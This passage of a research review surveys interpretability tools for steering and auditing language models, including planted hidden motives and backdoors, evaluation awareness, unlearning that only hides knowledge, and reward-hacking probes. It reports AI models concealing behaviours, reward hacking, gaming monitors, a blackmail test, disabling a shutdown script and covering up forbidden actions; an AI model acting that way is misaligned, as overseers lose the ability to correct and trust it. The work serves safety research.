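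The case for steering is therefore strongest where prompting falls short. In Srivastav's tests, asking Qwen 3.5-2B to answer English prompts in Chinese worked 83 per cent of the time, steering 90 per cent, and the two together 95 per cent. Steering also has an adjustable strength, unlike a prompt. Most of these comparisons involve things a model will readily do when asked, so they don't show which method works better when a user tries to undo the operator's instructions.

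### Forecasting which vectors will work

If steering works for some behaviours and not others, it would help to know which in advance. Bhattarai and Alhanai tested whether the activations used to build a vector predict its steerability. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖s‖² / (Tr Σ⁺ + Tr Σ⁻)

Here s is the difference of means, Σ⁺ and Σ⁻ are the covariance matrices of the activations for desired and undesired answers, and Tr adds up the variances of all the entries. The ratio is high when the two sets of activations are far apart compared with the spread within each.

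In the made-up model with two numbers per activation, s was (2, 0), so ‖s‖² = 4. If each number has a variance of 0.5 within each set, the SNR is 4 / 2 = 2. If the variance of the second number rises to 4.5, the SNR falls to 4 / 10 = 0.4, although a probe on the first number would still separate the two sets as well as before. The SNR is affected by variation unrelated to the behaviour, so it doesn't measure readability.

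Bhattarai and Alhanai tested six models on 38 sets of multiple-choice questions about personas, truthfulness and safety. At each layer, they calculated the SNR on half of each set and the steerability slope on the other half. The correlation between SNR and slope was 0.76, so the SNR accounts for about 58 per cent of the variation in steerability. The correlation ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 across the models and was still 0.74 after they controlled for either the layer or the set of questions. But the rank correlation was only 0.56 when they controlled for the set of questions, so the SNR is less reliable for ranking the options for a single behaviour.

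One explanation is that noise shifts the vector away from the true direction. In artificial data where that direction was known, the SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely s matched it. Basic statistics also suggests this, since with n independent examples in each set, the expected squared error of s is the denominator of the SNR divided by n. Part of the correlation between the SNR and the slope could also come from the length of s. Unless the vectors are rescaled to a common length, a longer s raises the SNR and also makes a larger edit at the same α, which steepens the slope. But length can't explain all of the correlation, because a measure that ignores length, the average cosine similarity between s and the differences within individual pairs of answers, did nearly as well. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) had already linked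 this measure to reliable steering in Llama 2.

These results can be reconciled with AxBench, where good separation did not lead to good steering, because the two studies made different comparisons. Bhattarai and Alhanai compared behaviours and layers using one method, while Wu and colleagues compared methods for a given concept. Clean separation can be a sign that a difference of means will work, even if choosing the direction that separates best is a poor way to find a steering vector. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) warns that directions that separate examples very well may even produce the opposite behaviour.

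This is fairly good evidence that analysis can forecast control, but it covers only one steering method and the logits of multiple-choice answers. An operator with test questions can also measure the slope directly, so the forecast mainly saves time. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) addresses the harder problem of predicting damage before anyone applies the vector.

### Why behaviour can flip at a threshold

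Predicting the effect of a given strength is a separate problem, and it has a surprisingly simple answer in some settings. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat a model as if it held a belief about which persona it should adopt. Examples of the persona in the prompt are evidence. Steering changes the prior, the belief before any evidence. If p is the probability of an answer that fits the persona, their equation is

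log(p / (1 − p)) = b + cα + γNᵏ

The left side is the log-odds, which is zero when p is 1/2. On the right, b is the starting point, c is the effect of one unit of steering strength, and N is the number of examples. The constants γ and k describe how evidence builds up. If k were 1, every example would count equally, as each coin flip does for an ideal observer. Bigelow and colleagues gave later examples less weight because earlier studies had found that pattern in language models.

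Suppose b = −6, c = 2, γ = 1 and k = 1/2. With four examples and α = 1, the log-odds are −6 + 2 + 2 = −2, so p = 1 / (1 + e²), or about 12 per cent. The table gives p for other combinations.

| Examples in the prompt | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 1.8% | 11.9% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 11.9% | 50% |
| 16 | 11.9% | 50% | 88.1% |
| 36 | 50% | 88.1% | 98.2% |

Each step in α adds exactly 2 to the log-odds. The first step raises the probability by less than 2 percentage points without examples, but by 38 points with 16 examples. An operator who tested the vector only on short prompts would think it was weak, and then see the behaviour far more often in a long conversation.

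Setting the log-odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the persona becomes the more likely choice:

N* = (−(b + cα) / γ)^(1/k)

Here N* is 36 without steering, 16 with α = 1, and 64 with α = −1, which steers against the persona. This matters for many-shot jailbreaking, in which a user fills the prompt with examples of bad behaviour until the model imitates them. If the equation holds, steering against the persona delays the flip but does not prevent it.

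Bigelow and colleagues showed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 examples of a persona, such as a psychopath or a narcissist, and then asked whether it would make various statements. They fitted the four constants for each of five personas and predicted the results at steering strengths they had left out of the fit. The predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities and 0.97 with the actual flipping points. Other models gave similar results, including Llama-3.1-70B with a correlation of 0.98, although the flipping points were harder to predict in Qwen-2.5-7B (0.91).

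This is the best evidence that the effect of steering strength can be predictable, but the constants have to be fitted to each persona and model, so an operator must steer the model many times before predicting anything. The equation describes only averages over many prompts. It also fails at high strengths, beyond about 3 for some personas and 1.5 for others, where the answers drift towards 50/50 however many examples the prompt contains. Steering had no clear effect on one small model, Phi-4-mini.

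Any steering vector that shifts the difference between two logits in proportion to α will produce the same S-shaped curve, so the good fit does not show that the model holds beliefs in this form. A constant shift could equally represent a changed prior or a fixed amount of extra evidence. The operator can use the equation under either interpretation.

*Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) found the same kind of curve when models were steered between short and long time horizons. S-shaped curves fitted the probabilities almost perfectly, with a median R² of 0.99999 over 468 fits. The position of the curve was less dependable than its shape. The median steering strength needed to reach a probability of one half was 0.33 under one prompt condition and 0.47 under the other.

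The effect of steering is harder to predict for longer text than for a single token. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives how the probability of a concept should change with the steering strength, α. The predictions for the next token mostly held, except when the researchers steered early layers. For whole generated passages, the predictions were right more often than not, and the curves were cleaner for joy than for lying.

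## Can activation analyses reveal what a model has learned?

An operator who steers a model has already decided which behaviour to change, but an auditor may not know which behaviour to look for. If the auditor suspects something specific, for example that a coding model cheats on its tests, examples of cheating are easy to collect and a probe may be enough to test the suspicion. But an auditor who wants to know whether training has left anything unexpected in the model has no target for a probe, and needs a tool for generating hypotheses.

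It is also much harder to measure how well such an open search works. For a suspected behaviour, a researcher can count errors on cases with known answers. But nobody has a full list of what a language model has learned, so researchers can't count what an open search has missed. To test a search anyway, they plant a behaviour in a model and give the model to an auditor who doesn't know what the behaviour is.

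### Finding a planted behaviour

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic turned this idea into a game for teams of human auditors. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the model they audited, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its training began with synthetic documents about an invented Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, the models that score answers during reinforcement learning. These included a liking for chocolate in recipes and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why. To win, auditors had to discover the motive connecting the odd behaviours, which was to do whatever the model expected a reward model to score highly.

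Three of the four teams succeeded. Later that year, Trenton Bricken and colleagues replaced the teams with AI agents. The agents could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but not with one trained on data that lacked the synthetic documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that the successful SAE may have been little more than a complicated way of searching for incriminating training data.

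Testing tools on one model with one hidden behaviour can't show which tools work in general. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, therefore built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Each has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training either on conversations that demonstrate it or on 40,000 fictional documents that describe it. They then trained each model not to disclose its behaviour, using one of two methods. Supervised fine-tuning used only example answers that kept the behaviour hidden, while KTO also penalised answers that disclosed it.

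The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Model continues plain text, many prompts | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's next message, many prompts | 53.2% |
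| Auditor supplies the start of the reply, many prompts | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use activations. In each, another language model writes a varied set of prompts and the auditor reads the results. When the auditor wrote the prompts itself, these tools did no better than ordinary chat, so most of the gain seems to come from trying many different prompts.

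Tools that read or change activations helped on some models. Where Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the behaviour with documents and used supervised fine-tuning to train models not to confess it, five such tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average. On models trained with KTO, they lowered it by three or four percentage points. SAEs helped little overall but made a difference in individual cases. The agent found one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 with an SAE, but it found the bias in 15 with each of two prompting tools.

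Auditing agents can fail even when their tools give them useful evidence. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passes the tests. The SAE found a feature for the input and output format of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the agents kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Steering models towards honesty made the audits worse because the models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agents pursued these. Sheshadri and colleagues call such failures a "tool-to-agent gap" and think it may narrow as agents improve. Haiku 4.5 is a weak auditor by current standards, so the ranking of the tools may already have changed.

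Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the success rates also don't show how often an auditor would accuse a harmless model. Rosu and Wang (2026) faced this problem in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, where they trained agents to audit by conversation. Agents rewarded for alarming findings learned to fabricate them. Comparing pairs of investigations gave a better reward, but they also had to include models without any planted behaviour to keep false alarms low. Their best agent, a trained Haiku 4.5, scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6. It also scored 99.6 out of 100 for avoiding false alarms, and its skills carried over to the AuditBench models.

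### Turning activations into text and back

An SAE gives an auditor a list of active features, each with a label that may be wrong. The natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, instead produces a few short paragraphs about a single activation. It consists of two further copies of the model under study:

1. The verbaliser receives an activation *h* in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description z.
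2. The reconstructor receives only the description and computes an activation ĥ from it.
3. Training compares the two activations and adjusts both copies to reduce the error ‖*h* − ĥ‖².

The reconstructor learns by regression and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error. The design resembles an SAE with text in place of the list of feature strengths, and it also needs no labels.

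The reconstruction error doesn't measure whether the text makes sense, so the two networks could in principle invent a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore ask Claude Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model would be processing at a given point in a passage, and first train both copies on its summaries. A penalty then keeps the verbaliser close to the style of these summaries. After the initial training, the reconstructions account for 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raises this to between 60 and 80 per cent. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French makes the reconstruction only slightly worse, so the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

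A description can still be wrong. For example, given a passage about Korean royal records, the verbaliser named a historical source that isn't in the passage. Such errors are common, and training did not make them rarer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme are more reliable than claims about details, and that true claims are more likely than false ones to recur at neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim also harms the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to check individual claims.

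All these checks concern claims about the text, which a reader can compare with the original. Auditors are interested in claims about the model's reasoning, which can't be checked this way because there is no original to compare them with. The verbaliser is a capable language model, so it may infer something plausible that the activation does not contain. A small reconstruction error doesn't rule this out, because a description that captures the text well will usually lead to a good reconstruction even if it also includes things the activation does not contain.

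Editing a description is a more direct test. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the description of the activation at the line break mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description and changed the related words to match. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and used the difference between the two outputs as a steering vector. This changed the rhyme about half the time, which suggests that the model uses some of what the description captured.

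The auditing game is one measure of how useful activation analyses are in practice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an autoencoder and an SAE for Marks and colleagues' model on generic data and gave them to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports the success rates of agents that had no access to the model's training data. Agents with the autoencoder found the hidden motive in 12 to 15 per cent of runs, compared with less than 3 per cent for agents without it, even when they had other interpretability tools.

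This is an improvement on a hard version of the task, but the agents still missed the motive in at least 85 per cent of runs. The autoencoder mostly helped them connect odd behaviours to a common cause and did little to help them find more of those behaviours. When the agents could search the documents from the model's first stage of training, search worked well on its own and the autoencoder added nothing. The results also depend on which layer the autoencoder is trained on. One trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model turned up references to individual preferences but not to reward models.

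The verbaliser also started as a copy of the audited model, so it too had learned about the invented Oxford paper. When it mentions the paper, the information may come from its own weights rather than from the activation. An auditor who wants to find out what the model has learned can use the answer in either case, but the answer is weaker evidence of what the model was processing when it produced the activation.

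### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the method on a question with no planted answer. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude learns that an engineer is about to replace it and is having an affair. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 decided against blackmail without mentioning that the situation might be a test, but a description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

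The researchers measured how common this is by taking 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses, generating a description for each token, and having a language model check whether any description referred to being tested. By this measure, Opus 4.6 showed awareness of being tested in 16 per cent of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding, and on 26 per cent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. The rate in ordinary conversations was under 1 per cent. Ten of the 16 evaluations had rates above 5 per cent, and in 7 of those the model never mentioned a test in its output.

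The researchers couldn't directly check what the model believed, so they tested whether the measure rose and fell as expected. It was higher on most evaluations than in real use. It also rose when they steered the model towards awareness of being tested and fell when they steered it away. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to seem more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same for all eleven, though several of the differences were too small to distinguish from noise.

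These checks make it unlikely that the descriptions are arbitrary, but a verbaliser that detected the typical format of a test would pass both, even if the model had inferred nothing from that format. Test prompts look different from ordinary requests, and rewriting them removes some of the difference. The steering check doesn't rule out this explanation because the researchers added the vector at every layer, including the one the autoencoder reads, so the verbaliser may have described the vector itself.

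The measure can also miss a model's awareness that it is being tested. In the blackmail test, the model's suspicion appeared more often in its own statements than in the descriptions, and even tokens next to such a statement had descriptions that did not mention a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the figures to compare evaluations rather than to estimate how strongly the model believes anything. They don't show that Opus 4.6 would behave worse if it did not suspect a test.

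In another case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. For one such message, descriptions of the model's activations referred to Russian long before the answer began, and before the message mentioned vodka, the only obvious cue. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, which they confirmed by finding examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. The activations helped them find the cause of a behaviour that was already visible in the model's output.

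### Text that can be checked by running the model

Nobody can verify a description by feeding it back into the original model. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, avoid the problem by generating examples in place of descriptions. Their generator is a language model that receives a direction v and writes a text x. The score of the text is

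s(v, x) = max over t of cos(v, h_t(x))

where h_t(x) is the original model's activation at token t of the text. The cosine is 1 when the activation points exactly along v and 0 when the two are at right angles. Reinforcement learning trains the generator to write texts with a high score. Anyone with access to the original model can run a text through it and confirm the score.

One passage in the researchers' tests is about a shopping cart with a bad wheel and never mentions a shop. The generator used the activation at the passage's final full stop to write a sentence about the aisles of a grocery store. To test the method on steering vectors, the researchers gave a language model eight generated texts and asked it to pick the vector's concept from ten options. All the results are for one model, Qwen3.6-27B.

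| Method | Text concepts | Personality traits and attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Generated examples | 95.8% | 83.7% |
| Natural language autoencoder | 92.8% | 85.7% |
| Jacobian lens | 85.3% | 71.4% |
| Search through 10 million tokens of web text | 61.4% | 51.3% |

The generator and the autoencoder performed about equally well here. The autoencoder was better at naming an unstated intermediate step in a factual question, scoring 81.5 per cent to the generator's 50.0 per cent, although its texts were about four times as long.

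The tests on backdoors are more relevant to auditing. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. The researchers made 48 small modifications to the model. One makes it produce words such as "rage" and "hate" after the word "Norway". Each modification reads the activation along one direction and writes to it along another. For triggers that are ordinary words, 85 per cent of the texts generated from the writing direction contained one of the planted words. The reading direction revealed the trigger in 69 per cent of texts when the researchers chose the better of v and −v, and in 35 per cent when they counted both.

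The generator never found the trigger when it was a three-digit code. This is a serious gap, since someone hiding a backdoor would sensibly choose an arbitrary code. The test was also easier than a real audit because the researchers knew which two directions to examine, while ordinary training changes a model along a great many directions.

Running the model confirms that a given text activates the direction, but other kinds of text may activate it too. When De Schamphelaere and colleagues had a language model describe SAE features from generated texts, the descriptions covered 38 per cent of the passages that activate the feature, compared with 71 per cent for descriptions based on real passages. The generated texts were too similar to each other. For 11 per cent of features, eight attempts typically produced no text that activated the feature. Failures were common for features that respond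 to lists and tables and very rare for features that respond to a topic, so an auditor can't expect the method to work equally well for all features.

### Single neurons and knowledge that seems forgotten

The methods so far require training a second network to read the first. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026) examines how much an auditor can learn from the model's own neurons. Researchers had largely given up on neurons because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated topics. However, Shone and Dunlap's companion study found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in at most about 1 per cent of sampled cases. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire reached a similar view that month in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), finding that neurons are predictable and that short descriptions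 fit them.

Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by the passages that activate them and by what they add to the output, according to the Jacobian lens. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. As steering vectors, they worked about as well as vectors from trained methods. Shone and Dunlap also compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours planted in the model, including backdoors. The comparison requires the earlier version of the model, which a developer has but an outside evaluator may not.

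The researchers also examined unlearning, which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. According to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, they tested 23 models after unlearning on 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. When the models had to pick a letter from A to D, some scored close to 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

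Analysing the neurons helps explain how this happens. Some methods work like a backdoor, in that text about cybersecurity triggers a disturbance in the rest of the computation. With two of the methods, removing a single direction from the activations raised the share of questions where the correct answer ranked first from 32–47 per cent to 72–84 per cent. Other methods let the model work out the answer but suppress it in the last layers. In several models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons made some of the suppressed answers rank first again.

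Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide knowledge rather than remove it. The evidence is strong because it includes interventions and because other work supports the same conclusion. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained models on some of the facts they were meant to have forgotten, and the models recovered 88 per cent of their original accuracy on other facts that could not be inferred from those. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a controlled study in which changed questions and strategic prompts showed that information could survive after standard tests suggested the model had forgotten it.

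But the comparison of answer probabilities uses only the model's outputs, as does Microsoft's study, so a careful evaluator could have found the surviving knowledge without examining activations. The neuron analysis also shows how each method hides the knowledge, and therefore how little someone with access to the weights would have to change to recover it.

### Probes for reward hacking

Reward hacking is a suspected behaviour, and a common one. A model reward hacks when it earns a reward through a shortcut, such as finding the answer key, instead of doing the task as intended. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (September 2026) reports it in 50 to 96 per cent of runs across three open models and three agent benchmarks. Its broad definition includes copying a remembered solution when the instructions ask for an original one.

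Goodfire's researchers looked for a direction that accompanies this behaviour by taking the difference of means between activations on simple synthetic code examples. They then searched internet text for the passages that most strongly activate this direction. One passage described manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests, and another described a network that cheated by hiding information in an image. The researchers take this as evidence that the direction represents a real concept rather than an artifact of the code examples.

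The passages support that, but they only describe cheating and are not examples of it. A direction that responds to the topic might also respond when a model considers a shortcut but doesn't take it, or when it reads about someone else taking one. The passages therefore can't show that models "know" they are cheating.

Goodfire reports that its probes detect cases that language models miss when monitoring another model's written reasoning, and that the probes generalise well beyond their training data. Probes also use little enough compute to run during training, when models produce too much text for people to read. Whether they are good enough for a new task depends on two error rates, the share of hacks they miss and the share of honest runs they flag. The second is easy to overlook when hacking is common. If 90 per cent of runs contain a hack, a probe that flags every run is right 90 per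 cent of the time, even though it wrongly flags every honest run.

Suppose a hypothetical probe catches 80 per cent of hacks and wrongly flags 10 per cent of honest runs. If half of the runs on a task contain a hack, 89 per cent of the probe's alarms are correct. If only 1 per cent of runs do, that falls to 7 per cent, and someone has to sort the real hacks from the false alarms. The same probe could therefore be very useful on the benchmarks that Goodfire studied and of little use on a task where models rarely cheat.

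A probe may also stop working if developers penalise whatever it flags. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes how penalties from a monitor can teach a model to hack in ways the monitor doesn't detect. Hu, Ward and colleagues instead confine what the model learns from detected hacks to a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. In small models with simple monitors, this also prevented hacks that the monitors had missed. The monitors they discuss read text, but penalising what a probe flags would similarly push the model towards activations that the probe doesn't flag. An auditor should know whether a probe was used in training before relying on it.

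### How far a clean audit should lower suspicion

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an auditor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden loyalty to some government, and that an audit would find such a loyalty 60 per cent of the time. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would have the loyalty. The audit would find it in 60 of them and clear the other 40, along with the 900 models without it. Of the 940 cleared models, 40 would still have the loyalty, so the probability for a model that passes the audit falls from 10 to about 4.3 per cent.

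In general, if p is the probability before the audit, d the detection rate and f the rate of false alarms,

P(behaviour, given a clean audit) = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

The table assumes that there are no false alarms.

| Detection rate | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.2% | 44.4% |
| 60% | 4.3% | 28.6% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 9.1% |

If a search usually misses its target, finding nothing is only weak evidence that the target is absent. False alarms make both outcomes less informative. If the audit in the example also flagged 30 per cent of harmless models, a clean result would leave the probability at 6 per cent, and a flag would raise it only to 18 per cent.

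Repeating the audit helps only if its failures are independent. Three clean audits, each with an independent 60 per cent chance of detection, would lower the probability that the model has the loyalty from 10 to 0.7 per cent. But if the audit always finds the loyalty in 60 per cent of the models that have it and never finds it in the rest, two more audits would add nothing, and the probability would stay at the 4.3 per cent reached after the first.

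AuditBench suggests that failures cluster in particular behaviours. Using chat alone, the agent found an exaggerated concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to agree with users who are wrong in only 17 of 64. If an auditor initially put the probability of each behaviour at 10 per cent, a clean audit would lower it to about 0.7 per cent for the first and 7.5 per cent for the second. An auditor can calculate this only for behaviours that someone has named and tested, because the detection rate for behaviours nobody has thought of is unknown.

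### Do planted behaviours resemble natural ones?

The detection rates all come from planted behaviours, which may be unusually easy to find. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Julian Minder and colleagues compared models before and after training on a narrow topic. Even on the first few tokens of unrelated text, the difference in activations revealed the topic. Adding this difference to the activations as a steering vector made the model write text similar to its new training data. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their own models may have the same weakness, since a behaviour that emerges gradually during long, varied training might not leave such a concentrated trace.

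Planted behaviours can also be harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess, whereas no one trained a model to conceal a natural fault such as the Russian replies. The success rate in finding the planted behaviours depended heavily on the training methods. Averaged over all tools, it was 51.3 per cent for the easiest combination of methods and 22.2 per cent for the hardest. We don't know where in this range, if anywhere, a dangerous behaviour in a frontier model would fall.

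This uncertainty affects output-based audits just as much. Activation analyses help most when a model has a reason to keep something out of its output or has been trained to do so. In a 2025 auditing game, for example, Jordan Taylor and colleagues found that outputs alone were not enough to identify models that deliberately underperform. For behaviours that show up in ordinary use, testing a large and varied set of prompts has so far been a better use of effort.

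A developer can reduce the uncertainty by planting several behaviours in copies of the model under audit, using training as close as possible to the model's own, and mixing these with unmodified copies. The same auditors would then examine all the copies with the same tools and budget, without knowing which is which. This would give a detection rate and a false-alarm rate to report alongside the audit's result.

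## Is a theory of the structure needed, or only tools that work?

A developer can plant behaviours in copies of a model to measure how often an audit finds them, but this does not explain why the audit finds some and misses others. Researchers disagree about how much that explanation matters. Some want a theory of what activations contain before anyone relies on tools that read or change them. Others think a tool only needs to do well on realistic tests, and that the field may not have time to wait for a theory.

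### Predicting the structure before looking

Anyone who searches activations for long enough will find patterns. If a researcher tests 100 variables that have nothing to do with a model, and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing by accident, about five will pass. It is then easy to report only those five.

Simplex tries to avoid this by working out the structure first. The Mess3 fractal follows from how an observer's beliefs change, and isn't visible in the strings of A's, B's and C's or in the three-state source that emits them. So the researchers could calculate it without looking at a network, and then test a prediction that could have been wrong.

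The group also thinks that theory should guide the design of tools. SAEs assume that, if the network had enough room, each concept would have its own rarely active direction at right angles to all the others. Belief states don't fit that assumption, since the thousands of points in the Mess3 fractal all lie in one plane. If language models store beliefs this way, a tool designed around belief states should do better than an SAE.

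The theory may accommodate too many results. Simplex first expected activations to lie within a simplex, and later extended the theory to a wider range of shapes. The theory still makes a sharp prediction for an artificial source, but a researcher who found an unexpected shape with ordinary text could propose a different source to match it.

### Geometry as a blueprint

Goodfire starts from the shapes in a model's activations and argues that they provide "a practical blueprint for steering model behavior". Its best argument is that the curves for activations and outputs matched, although they could have differed. Goodfire hopes to use this kind of control both during training and while a model runs.

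The researchers accept that they are only beginning to understand how geometry drives behaviour. A theory of the structure would be most useful to an operator who wants behaviour that has no examples, but most of the steering curves so far depend on labelled examples.

### The pragmatic turn at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's interpretability team used to pursue complete reverse-engineering, which means explaining everything a network computes in terms of its parts. In December 2025 it announced that it had changed its approach. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends that researchers start from a goal that matters for safety, choose a proxy task (a measurable problem on current models that stands in for that goal), and try the simplest methods first. The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and particularly values work that would help if very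 powerful AI arrives in two to five.

*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers can make progress on safety without complete understanding, and uses Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to zero, but largely because the model recognised the tests and chose the most ethical action. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. The best vector came from a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better despite years of work on them.

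Another possible explanation for the 8 per cent is that the vector contains something related to misbehaviour, so subtracting the vector caused the bad behaviour instead of uncovering it. The DeepMind researchers doubt this but list it as something to check.

Their doubts about elaborate tools come partly from their own work on SAEs. They spent much of 2024 making SAEs more accurate at a given level of sparsity, and later concluded that this had taught them little about whether SAEs were useful. In March 2025 they published negative results from a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. An ordinary linear probe uses the whole activation. A sparse SAE probe uses only a few features:

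prediction = Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ + c, with most of the weights wᵢ equal to zero

Ordinary probes generally worked better than the sparse probe on prompts unlike the training data. The researchers had expected the opposite, because a classifier built from a few meaningful features should have less chance to learn accidental patterns, such as a phrase that happens to be common in the harmful examples.

The SAE's reconstruction error may be part of the reason. A probe given only the features can't use anything in *a* − â, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Google DeepMind notes that larger SAEs capture concepts that smaller ones leave in this remainder, which therefore contains meaningful information.

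The result is evidence against using SAEs to detect a known target, but it may not hold for every target. The team cites work by Nguyen and colleagues in which SAE features seemed better for detecting personal information, although not on English text alone. The team still considers SAEs a powerful way to discover things that nobody thought to look for, and has made them a lower priority but not abandoned them.

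Sometimes the simplest method doesn't involve activations. Researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro maths problems and warned it that the computer would shut down before it finished them. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script. This looked like self-preservation, but its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied.

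### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar shift. Its main aim had been to break models down into interpretable components and describe how they work together. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, had hoped that looking inside models would help developers block all jailbreaks systematically and set bounds on a model's possible errors. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now favours research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

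One reason is that written reasoning may become a poorer guide to what models are doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The Gemini investigation worked because the model's written reasoning showed what confused it. Investigators can't count on that if more of the reasoning happens only in activations.

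Models have also misbehaved in ways that need investigating. Lindsey mentions cyberattacks on real people and systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Finding the cause often means working out what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or which part of the situation influenced it. The team also wants to predict how training will affect a model's alignment.

Anthropic is continuing some basic research on model cognition and on generalisation (how the effects of training carry over to new situations). It is also looking for ways to describe cognition at different levels of abstraction. It is therefore moving away from full decomposition as the main way to understand models, but is still open to other theories.

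### Is full understanding out of reach?

The DeepMind team doubts that anyone will soon reverse-engineer a large model, for several reasons. Concepts may overlap within and across layers, and SAEs leave errors that show no sign of disappearing. Later layers often compensate for an edit, which makes interventions hard to interpret. Models also work through long conversations and use tools, so explaining one pass through the network isn't enough. The team suspects that a network has some clear structure that drives its behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules that also matter for performance.

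In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Goodfire's Nick Cammarata argues that much of this pessimism rests on a mistake. Superposition was the leading explanation for neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things. In a well-known example from InceptionV1, an early image model, a car feature appeared to spread across a set of dog neurons. Cammarata helped find that circuit and now says that no later part of the network uses that combination of neurons.

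He retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping the size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with at least 99 per cent in the new version. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 per cent of the cases examined had one main function and another 7 per cent had two related ones. The way a neuron develops explains many of the odd combinations. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

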